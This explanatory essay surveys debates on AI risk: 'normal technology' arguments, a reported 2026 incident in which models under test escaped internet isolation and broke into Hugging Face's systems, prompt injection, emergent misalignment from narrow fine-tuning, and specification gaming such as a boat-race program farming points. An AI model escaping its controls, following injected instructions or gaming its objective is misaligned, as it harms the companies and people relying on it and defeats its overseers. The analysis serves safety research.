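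Companies also rely on people to catch a system's errors when those people are in no position to do so. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people who only watch a machine lose concentration, so the driver was a poor backup. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. A clerk who approves 400 of an AI agent's payments a day is in much the same position.

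Some of the worst failures happen without a faulty decision at the time of the accident. Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl, where operators insisted that they had followed procedure and the danger came from how the reactor's parts interacted in a state its designers had not intended. They conclude that adding a filter or a second model to check the first does not make a system safe, even if each part works well when engineers test it separately.

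This account of why accidents happen is persuasive, with two reservations. First, Kroll and colleagues start from disasters and look back for causes, but many rushed, secretive companies have never had a disaster. Their method can therefore identify plausible warning signs, but not how often those signs precede a catastrophe. Second, and more relevant to whether AI is new, an organisation with familiar failings can have technology that poses new dangers. A factory inspector in 1900 would have recognised the haste behind Chernobyl, but no boiler of that time could have contaminated half a continent.

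Drawing on the system safety tradition, Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because engineers must design safety into a whole system, not just a model. His methods continue those of older engineering, but he is less favourable to general AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are.

### Two predictions about the limits of ability

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they make two predictions that could count against the argument if they turn out wrong. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

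Their reason is that people already perform close to the limit in both areas, and that most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, makes the idea more exact. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event has probability p on the available information and the forecaster says q, then

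expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster's own error adds (q − p)² to the expected score, and no forecaster can remove the remaining p(1 − p). Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22 and a forecast of exactly 70% has one of 0.21, so perfect judgement would barely change the score.

The weak point is that p depends on the available information. Somebody who has read the national polls may give a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election. Somebody who has also read every local newspaper might have good reason to say 95%, and would then have an expected score of about 0.05. Nobody knows how much of the apparent randomness in politics comes from missing information, and AI systems are good at reading a lot quickly.

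The Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website, gives some evidence about the prediction. Anyone can enter, and everyone forecasts the same events, many of them political. In the summer of 2025 a system from Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth, ahead of most of the people who took part. This doesn't refute the prediction, because seven entrants did better and most people in the contest are volunteers working alone, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind trained people, preferably in teams. But the result is more than a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so it gives little reason for confidence that the prediction still holds.

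The evidence on persuasion fits this view less well. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters (Hackenburg et al., 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

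Debating champions and professional canvassers surely count as trained humans, and a threefold difference is meaningful. It is less clear that the people AI persuaded acted against their self-interest. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a similar, earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so the study did not show that AI could talk anyone into something dangerous. The same objection applies to the new result, because a person who gives money to a good cause may be glad to have given it.

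The prediction as worded therefore still stands. But the reasoning behind it looks weaker, because if human persuaders were close to the limit of what is possible, AI should not have beaten professionals by so much at a similar task. It would be hard to explain why the limit is far above human ability for soliciting donations but no higher than human ability for selling bad investments. The prediction is also hard to test directly, since an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers persuade volunteers to do themselves serious harm, so the first clear evidence may well come from fraud cases.

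### The AI Futures Project's reply

The main reply to the essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project. This California research group, directed by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The group says its biggest disagreement with the essay is about self-improvement. It expects AI to take over more and more of AI research within 2 to 10 years, until the resulting systems are so capable that any argument based on what AI can't do becomes irrelevant.

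It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor, in arguing that adoption is slow, looked at the most cautious users. A hospital that buys a tool for predicting sepsis holds meetings and trains its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anybody. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it in making clinical decisions. Another survey found that use of AI among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that an institution's caution doesn't stop everyone who works there from using AI, but they don't show how much anyone relied on the answers. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look over a treatment plan still chooses the treatment.

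The group also argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own products and have a strong incentive to use the newest ones immediately. If the danger comes from what happens inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals and factories matters much less.

The group agrees that some error in forecasting and persuasion is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at human ability. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that later identified "superforecasters", people who consistently did better than the previous best. Websites that combine many forecasts then did better than individual forecasters. At each stage somebody could have declared the current leaders unbeatable. This history doesn't show how much more improvement is possible, and the group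 concedes that forecasting is one of the likelier areas to have a limit.

The AI Futures Project accepts safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access while AI is roughly as capable as people, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. It compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords and spam filters are enough against ordinary criminals, but not against a determined intelligence service. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own employees are loyal. Likewise, the group would rather make sure that a very capable AI system has no goals that would lead it to defeat its safeguards than rely on the safeguards to stop it. The comparison is reasonable if such systems arrive, but it gives no independent reason to expect them, so it adds little for a reader who rejects the forecast about self-improvement.

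The group's objections to the word "speculative" do not depend on that forecast. Estimates of the risk of nuclear war also depend on unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, and they vary widely among forecasters. On Metaculus, a quarter of the forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%. The group sees the difference between these estimates and those for AI as one of degree, and warns against treating a very uncertain risk as if it were zero. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed the possibility of a global Covid pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions.

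This is partly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group admits that it inferred their advice to policymakers, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both research to reduce the uncertainty and general preparations that would help in many kinds of crisis. But the asteroid comparison does show what the two sides disagree about, which is how long people can safely wait to act on AI. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact and needed only a few more observations, so they lost almost nothing by waiting.

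### What Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, models that the company was testing got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

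They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, rather than when customers use them. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they had underestimated how uneven AI progress would be, so some abilities, including hacking, improved faster than they expected.

The admission about development and testing affects more of the 2025 argument than it may seem to, because the original essay set aside the speed of progress in AI methods on the grounds that risks came mainly from deployment, which is slow. A model being tested inside an AI company has not gone through the long series of trials that was supposed to catch a badly behaved system. The AI Futures Project had identified this weak point a year earlier, when it argued that AI companies were the adopters to watch.

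Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected market forces to do much to keep AI under control, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using commercially. Kroll and colleagues' account fits the incident better. If companies under pressure habitually cut corners, it is unsurprising that a leading AI company failed to use precautions it knew about. Both accounts belong to the continuity view, but they lead to different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves.

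They did not change their minds on other points. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. If so, the incident passes the method test. They still think an extra dollar spent on control does more good than one spent on trying to give models better aims. They also see the incident as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, the damage was limited, and the public reaction was fierce.

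That inference needs some caution, because an agent that hid its traces well would not appear in the known incidents. Still, if clumsy agents come before skilled ones, as seems likely, companies should get some warnings before the worst failures. AI as Normal Technology calls it an open question whether companies will act on those warnings, and describes this as a test of the whole framework.

The 2026 version of the view is also more conditional. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Now they reject the idea, common among security specialists, that companies need only apply 30-year-old methods to a new subject. They say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that control will keep up with the agents' growing abilities only if companies and researchers invest enough in it. They think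 it plausible that AI will change the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security, and they compare what may be coming to the Morris worm.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also defends this view, arguing that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones more than people admit. Its two writers are veterans of environmental debates who say they have no expertise in AI. Their experience is a fair reason to examine each supposed path to catastrophe closely, but it is not evidence about any particular AI system. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) had criticized the original essay, objecting that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

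The dispute about self-improvement remains open. An August 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance* reports, based on two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. In the underlying paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

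The strongest evidence against this view is METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, while a sceptic of such scenarios replied that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most worried, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. Faster progress on well-defined tests fits both positions, since Narayanan and Kapoor always expected AI to do a growing share of AI research. It would count against their view if a company's models improved so quickly that its engineers could no longer build and test the controls in time.

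## The view that trained systems defeat the methods that keep software safe

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control AI agents largely with existing safeguards. Other researchers accept that the harms are familiar, such as a payment to a thief or a missed diagnosis, but doubt that the old methods still prevent them. Engineers keep ordinary software safe by specifying what it must do, testing it against the specification, keeping strangers' input separate from the program's instructions, and fixing the code when something goes wrong. These methods work best when somebody has written the rules the system follows, which nobody does for a trained model.

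The argument does not require AI systems to have goals of their own, and much of it applies even to a model that only labels photographs. People who hold this view can agree that a risk passes the precedent test, because earlier computers did similar harm, and still argue that it fails the method test.

### NIST's list of differences from ordinary software

Appendix B of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), "How AI Risks Differ from Traditional Software Risks", lists 14 risks that NIST considers "new or increased" compared with those of ordinary software. NIST does not sort them by how general the system is, but about half apply to any trained model and the rest tend to grow as systems become more general.

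| Area | Any trained model | Grows with generality |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Unsuitable or biased training data; heavy dependence on large, complex data sets; data that go out of date | Privacy risks from combining personal data |
| Model | Changes in training that alter performance; opacity and results that are hard to reproduce | Scale and complexity; uncertainty from building on pre-trained models; the environmental cost of computing |
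| Testing and upkeep | Immature standards for testing and documentation; frequent maintenance as conditions drift | Unpredictable failures from emergent properties; difficulty in deciding what to test; side effects that are hard to predict or detect |

Epic's sepsis model is narrow, but it had several of the problems in the middle column. Its training data did not suit its purpose because they included antibiotics that doctors had already prescribed. The model could also become less accurate, with no change to its code, if a hospital changed its prescribing habits. A payroll program also goes out of date when tax law changes, but a programmer can read the new law and find the line of code to change.

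The right-hand column is harder to deal with because nobody knows in advance what people will use a general system for. Someone testing the sepsis model can compare its warnings with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, but no such comparison covers a system that both drafts contracts and repairs databases. Emergent properties, which nobody directly trained the model to have, make it even harder to choose tests. UC Berkeley researchers who commented on a draft of the framework agreed with the appendix and gave emergent properties as an example of something that needs its own approach. The division is rough, because some very large models have only one use, such as forecasting the weather.

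NIST also listed limits of earlier guidance, including that it could not deal comprehensively with attacks that trick a model or extract information about its training data. Nor could it account for the risks when one organisation trains a model for one field and another adapts it for a different field. Companies now usually adopt general AI this way, though it may have looked like a special case in 2023.

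The appendix supports this view less strongly than its title suggests. "New or increased" covers differences of degree as well as of kind, and NIST gives no measurements of how much larger any of the 14 risks is. NIST also considers its existing cybersecurity and privacy frameworks useful for AI. The appendix gives experts' considered judgement about where the old methods have gaps, but other evidence is needed to show whether those gaps can be closed.

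NIST is revising the framework but has not yet issued a new version. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect the items on bias and environmental impact, but it is no reason to change those on testing or opacity.

More recent work at NIST also suggests that the gaps remain. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST warns in the report that incident response procedures for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Participants worried that agents could fail faster than people can react. But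 NIST plans to update its existing incident response guide and add guidance on agents that go beyond their task, so it still treats the old procedures as a starting point.

### Why a safety assessment needs a defined use

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains in more detail why general systems are hard to assess. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it for Trail of Bits, a security company, and works from the tradition of system safety.

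Engineers begin a risk assessment by identifying hazards. They estimate how likely each hazard is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then decide how much of that risk is tolerable. Their judgments depend on what people use the system for, since a wrong digit matters far more in a bank transfer than in a draft letter.

Khlaaf also separates what a system is supposed to do from the harm it must avoid while doing it. A self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might add that it must not cross into a lane if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the first requirement and break the second. Similarly, a system can do exactly what its user intended and still injure somebody else, so Khlaaf objects to equating safety with alignment, which means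 getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions and values.

Such limits are hard to set without knowing where the system will operate. Makers of self-driving cars specify the conditions a car is designed to operate in, called its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so evidence from the motorway doesn't establish that the car is safe elsewhere. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every kind of transport.

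A general AI system is closer to the generic vehicle. Its developers sell it partly on its ability to do tasks they didn't list, so it has no defined use or operating envelope. Khlaaf concludes that such a system has so many possible applications that evaluating its safety as a whole is intractable.

A calculation for the invoice agent shows why the envelope matters to testers. Suppose that the company wants to be 95% confident that the agent sends fewer than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. If the real error rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent test payments would be

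(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This falls below 5% when n is about 30,000. So 30,000 error-free test payments would be enough if the test invoices were a fair sample of those the agent will receive. The company can take such a sample from its own records, although a fraudster's next forgery may not resemble anything in them. But nobody can take a fair sample of everything people might ask ChatGPT to do.

Khlaaf finds two limits to applying software safety techniques to AI. The first concerns tolerable risk. Designers of a control system set a target for how often a safety function may fail when it is needed, which for a shutdown valve might be one failure in 1,000 attempts. A trained model's outputs can vary from one run to the next, and it can fail in ways that nobody anticipated, so engineers cannot quantify those failures as they do the valve's.

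The second limit is that many techniques engineers use to check software do not transfer to trained models. These include static analysis, which examines code without running it, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Both depend on a system's design determining what it does. A trained model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer could prove that the training code has no errors and still not know whether the finished model would pay a forged invoice.

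*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no set of guardrails can be robust against every harmful prompt. Vassilev's employer, NIST (2026), presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof does little to separate AI from other software, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict whether every ordinary program will finish running. Engineers work around Turing's result by writing programs simple enough to check, but they have no comparable way to write a simple language model.

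Khlaaf still sees a use for safety engineering in AI. She builds on a US military standard for system safety and recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. The invoice agent's operating envelope, for example, might be limited to invoices in English, for less than $10,000, from suppliers already on file. The company could then test the agent on a sample of those invoices.

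This is a good answer for a company with one task in mind. But general systems are attractive partly because nobody has to build and check a new program for each job, and separate assessments bring back much of that work. The company also has to build the envelope's limits into the software around the model, because the agent can still negotiate with a supplier even if its instructions forbid it.

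The comparison can also make ordinary software look safer than it is. Most commercial programs never go through formal verification, and their makers find many faults only after customers complain. Khlaaf's argument is strongest for uses such as aircraft and medical devices, where engineers apply these techniques and regulators expect them to.

### Keeping instructions separate from data

An operating envelope is of little use if strangers can get the agent to leave it. Programmers eventually solved a similar problem with databases.

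Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor to a restaurant website searches for a name, the site may paste the name into a command that looks up the restaurant's street, with quotation marks to show where the name begins and ends. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an article from the Austrian computer security team CERT.at, gives the example of a restaurant called Fred's Pizza. The database reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the rest of the name as part of the command. An innocent search like this usually just causes an error, but an attacker can use the same flaw to get their own text run as instructions, which is called SQL injection.

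The solution is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs and sends the name separately. The command is already fixed when the database fills in the blank, so the database can only treat "Fred's Pizza" as a name to look for. The programmer doesn't need to work out which names are dangerous, because no text in that position can act as a command.

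*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why this solution does not carry over to language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote the article, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), with no separate place for data, and repeatedly predicts the next token. On an honest invoice, the sentence "Please use our new address from 1 March" is both information the agent needs and a request to act, so information and requests are hard to separate even in principle.

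Developers can mark the invoice as outside material, train the model to prioritize the company's instructions, or use a second program to look for suspicious text. These measures make prompt injection less likely to work, but David C regards them all as attempts to add a distinction to a technology that does not have one. He thinks developers may never prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

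A low failure rate is less reassuring when somebody is trying to cause the failure. If each attempt to mislead an agent has a 1% chance of success, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

With a correct parameterised query, SQL injection has essentially no chance of succeeding, however often the attacker tries. Real attempts are not independent, and David C points out that repeated failures may expose the attacker if the company keeps good logs. But this depends on somebody noticing the failures in time.

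People can make the same mistake. CERT.at recalls a chief executive who forwarded a fraudulent email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary thought the executive wanted them to do what the email demanded. Companies have long dealt with this by limiting what any one employee can do alone.

David C recommends the same approach for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable." He advises developers to limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. A model reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person, according to a simple rule he takes from an online discussion between two developers. Under this rule, an invoice agent reading a supplier's email could draft a reply but not make a payment, because the supplier has no right to make one.

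The method that stopped SQL injection therefore does not stop prompt injection, but the older safeguard of least privilege still works. It makes the agent less useful, though, because a supplier's message often explains the exception that the agent is there to handle. If a clerk must approve every payment that the message could lead to, much of the work returns to the clerk. David C acknowledges that the remaining risk may be too high for some uses.

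A technology that mixes control with content does not necessarily have to stay that way. Telephone engineers once had a comparable problem and solved it by redesigning the network. The American network used a tone of 2,600 hertz to signal changes in the state of a line, and sent it over the same circuits as callers' voices. The network responded to the tone whether it came from its own equipment or from a customer, so customers who reproduced it could operate parts of the network. Telephone companies later moved the control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach.

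Moving the signals was possible because the network did not have to interpret the conversations it carried, so it could send voices down one path and commands down another without losing anything. A language model, by contrast, has to use the meaning of an invoice to decide what to do about it, so the content has to influence the action. CERT.at knows of no equivalent of a parameterised query for language models, though somebody may still invent one.

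Even if researchers find a remedy for similar attacks on language models, the history of SQL injection suggests that harm could continue until companies adopt it. According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had adopted the remedy. Such attacks are now rare, but data was stolen for about a decade before they became so. Companies are adding language models to their products although no equally good remedy exists for them.

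### How training on one task changes others

A programmer who finds that a payment program misreads decimal commas fixes it by changing one part of the code. To correct a trained model, developers change its weights, which also produce much of its other behaviour. Stanford HAI mentions researchers who said that the weaknesses of trained models are often "features" rather than "bugs", because they can come from the same learned patterns that make a model useful.

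Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how far the effects of a small change can spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, which means they trained it further on a narrow task. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the training data consisted of 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code had a security weakness. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) defines as broad misalignment that results from fine-tuning on a narrow undesirable behaviour.

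*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* repeated the insecure-code experiment with incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than the insecure code had. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when someone reads through the training data.

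*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three models gave misaligned answers after researchers fine-tuned the models on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport. The researchers asked each model 168 questions from outside its training subject, eight times each.

| Subject of the bad advice | Misaligned answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 of 1,344 | 26.8% |
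| Finance | 464 of 1,344 | 34.5% |
| Sport | 367 of 1,344 | 27.3% |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, and that a low rate could hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. Fine-tuning also made the models' answers less coherent and some of the models less capable. A wrong answer may therefore reflect lost knowledge rather than a greater inclination to mislead, which makes it harder to say what counts as "misalignment". Lost knowledge would still concern an engineer, because it too is a case of a local change affecting something unrelated.

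The mathematics of training explains how such effects are possible. The training procedure uses a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the training answer a low probability. It also calculates a gradient, a list showing how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Let A be an insecure answer to a programming request and B a harmful answer to an unrelated question. After one small step of training on A,

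change in loss on B ≈ −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

Here η is the size of the step, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is zero, training on A leaves the loss on B almost unchanged. If it is positive, the loss on B falls too, so the harmful answer becomes more likely even though it was never in the training data. *Follow the Gradient* looks for this kind of overlap between insecure code and the harmful answers of misaligned models.

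In an ordinary program, an engineer can often show that two functions share no code or data, so changing one cannot alter what the other does. Functions can still interfere with each other, as happened at Knight Capital when new software triggered an old function, but investigators could trace that interaction through the code. Two behaviours of a trained model share millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours a change will affect.

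The overlap does not explain why the change is so broad. According to *Follow the Gradient*, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad material converge on a similar internal pattern for general misalignment. They argue that this broad solution is more stable and fits the training data better than one specific to a single task. Training may therefore more easily produce a model that gives bad advice about everything than one that gives bad advice only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals, so the cause is still disputed.

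Researchers have had little success in preventing the effect by changing other parts of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different pre-training, some of which were much less misaligned than others before fine-tuning. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three sets of bad material. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, which set the size of the training steps and when it changes. None clearly preserved better behaviour while letting the model learn the narrow task equally well.

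Zhang and colleagues did find that the misalignment varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. If that result holds up, developers might be able to choose which behaviours to retest after a change, as programmers already do with code.

These experiments show that training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in unrelated areas, but the researchers deliberately used bad answers, while a company repairing a model would use good ones. In the closest practical case, a company would train on bad answers by accident. For example, it might fine-tune its invoice agent on its clerks' past decisions, including some approvals of payments that they should have stopped. Those mistakes could teach the agent to approve bad invoices and also affect its behavior on other tasks. But they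 would be a small part of the data, so the effect might be much weaker than in the experiments or too small to notice.

### Evidence that developers can repair trained models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that faults in trained models can be repaired. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in small, publicly available models. The faults included deception, prompt injection and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

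Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, try it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and use the score to plan its next attempt. For every fault there were three to five benchmarks, and each score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

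If a model resisted a user's mistaken belief in 60% of cases before the repair and 70% afterwards, the repair closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark so that a method got no credit unless it improved on all of them. They also rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

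The repairs carried over to new material. For all ten faults, models repaired with the leading method scored better than the original on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, the repaired models scored better than the originals for almost every combination of fault and length. A method that the agents had developed against only one benchmark did not generalise as well. Broad effects from training can evidently help developers as well as harm them, provided that developers train against varied examples.

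In an early trial on a much stronger system, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training material for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the repaired version scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults. Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is a serious objection to any claim that nobody can repair a trained model. But such a repair differs from fixing a decimal-comma bug. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the agents' full set-up closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, so the models still gave in to mistaken users much of the time. The programmer can usually explain why the corrected code will read every amount in the same format properly, while the model's developer knows only that failures have become less frequent on the tests.

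Chen and colleagues also warn that reducing one fault can make another worse. Other researchers found that training a model to respond consistently when a user rephrases a request or adds pressure could reinforce bad tendencies the model already had. In the trial with Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues therefore had the agent work on all ten faults together and reject any repair that significantly worsened one of them. This is a sensible precaution, much like rerunning old tests after changing code, but it protects only against faults that somebody has written a test for. A new or very rare fault has no benchmark for the agents to improve on.

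Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often use such training to make models better at programming or at working as agents. The experiments on emergent misalignment give developers a reason to recheck the old faults after such training, even if it is unrelated to those faults.

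## The view that goal-pursuing systems are a new kind of hazard

A trained model can be hard to specify, test and repair even if it pursues no goal. Systems that choose actions by how well they serve a goal raise a separate worry. Such a system might work around a safeguard because the safeguard is in its way, whereas a payroll program with a bug gets past one only by accident. "Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about feelings. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because it picks moves that lead to a win and changes its plan when the opponent blocks it.

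### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program from IBM. It gave a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights would best have separated the games it won from those it lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

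Wiener thought such machines would be dangerous partly because they were so fast that people might understand a machine's strategy only after the machine had carried it out. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The other danger was a badly chosen goal. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to practise on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points and destroy the country. He wrote that people should therefore be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of research, traces the idea of alignment to that sentence.

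Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*).

Samuel was right that a machine needs no will to do any of this, and Wiener hardly disagreed. Samuel (1981) reminded readers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* that Wiener had in 1952 attributed the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than to an independent will. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

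Samuel's account of where the subsidiary intentions come from does not fit later systems well. He chose the features that his checkers program weighed, but the developers of a language model choose neither the features nor the weights, and none of them has read all the text it is trained on. In 1981 Samuel judged that Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified. That was reasonable after two decades in which most computers followed written rules, but it is weak evidence about the risks of machines that devise their own plans.

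Wiener was right that learning machines would find strategies their makers had not foreseen, and that a mistake in the goal matters more as the machine gets better at pursuing it. But today's language models are not much like his literal-minded genies. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, discussed a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles per hour. They called such failures of instruction "not a new problem", and wanted AI systems to work out what people intend and to ask when unsure. Language models can now usually work out what people intend, and an assistant asked for the quickest route to the airport doesn't suggest endangering pedestrians to get there.

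### The modern argument, premise by premise

People often connect the danger of goal-pursuing AI with an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and that the AI Futures Project expects. Dietterich and Horvitz doubted it because computer science has found limits on how efficiently any algorithm can learn and reason. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna replied to sceptics who dismissed AI risk for that reason. She thought an explosion relatively likely, but she would have expected general AI to threaten humanity's survival even if she had known that an explosion was impossible.

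The part of the argument that concerns safeguards has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system chooses means that its designers did not list.
2. Gaining resources and avoiding interruption help with many different goals.
3. The system can model the people who oversee it, including what they check and when.
4. Its safeguards therefore face a search for gaps as well as random faults.

Narrow programs already reach their goals in ways their designers did not specify. Krakovna gives the example of an experiment by Bird and Layzell. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones, to design an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. An oscillator is a circuit that generates its own regular signal, but the algorithm produced a crude radio that picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*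 (2025) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, so it learned to circle and collect them instead of finishing the race. Neither program could do much harm, because they could only rearrange a circuit and steer a boat on a screen, respectively.

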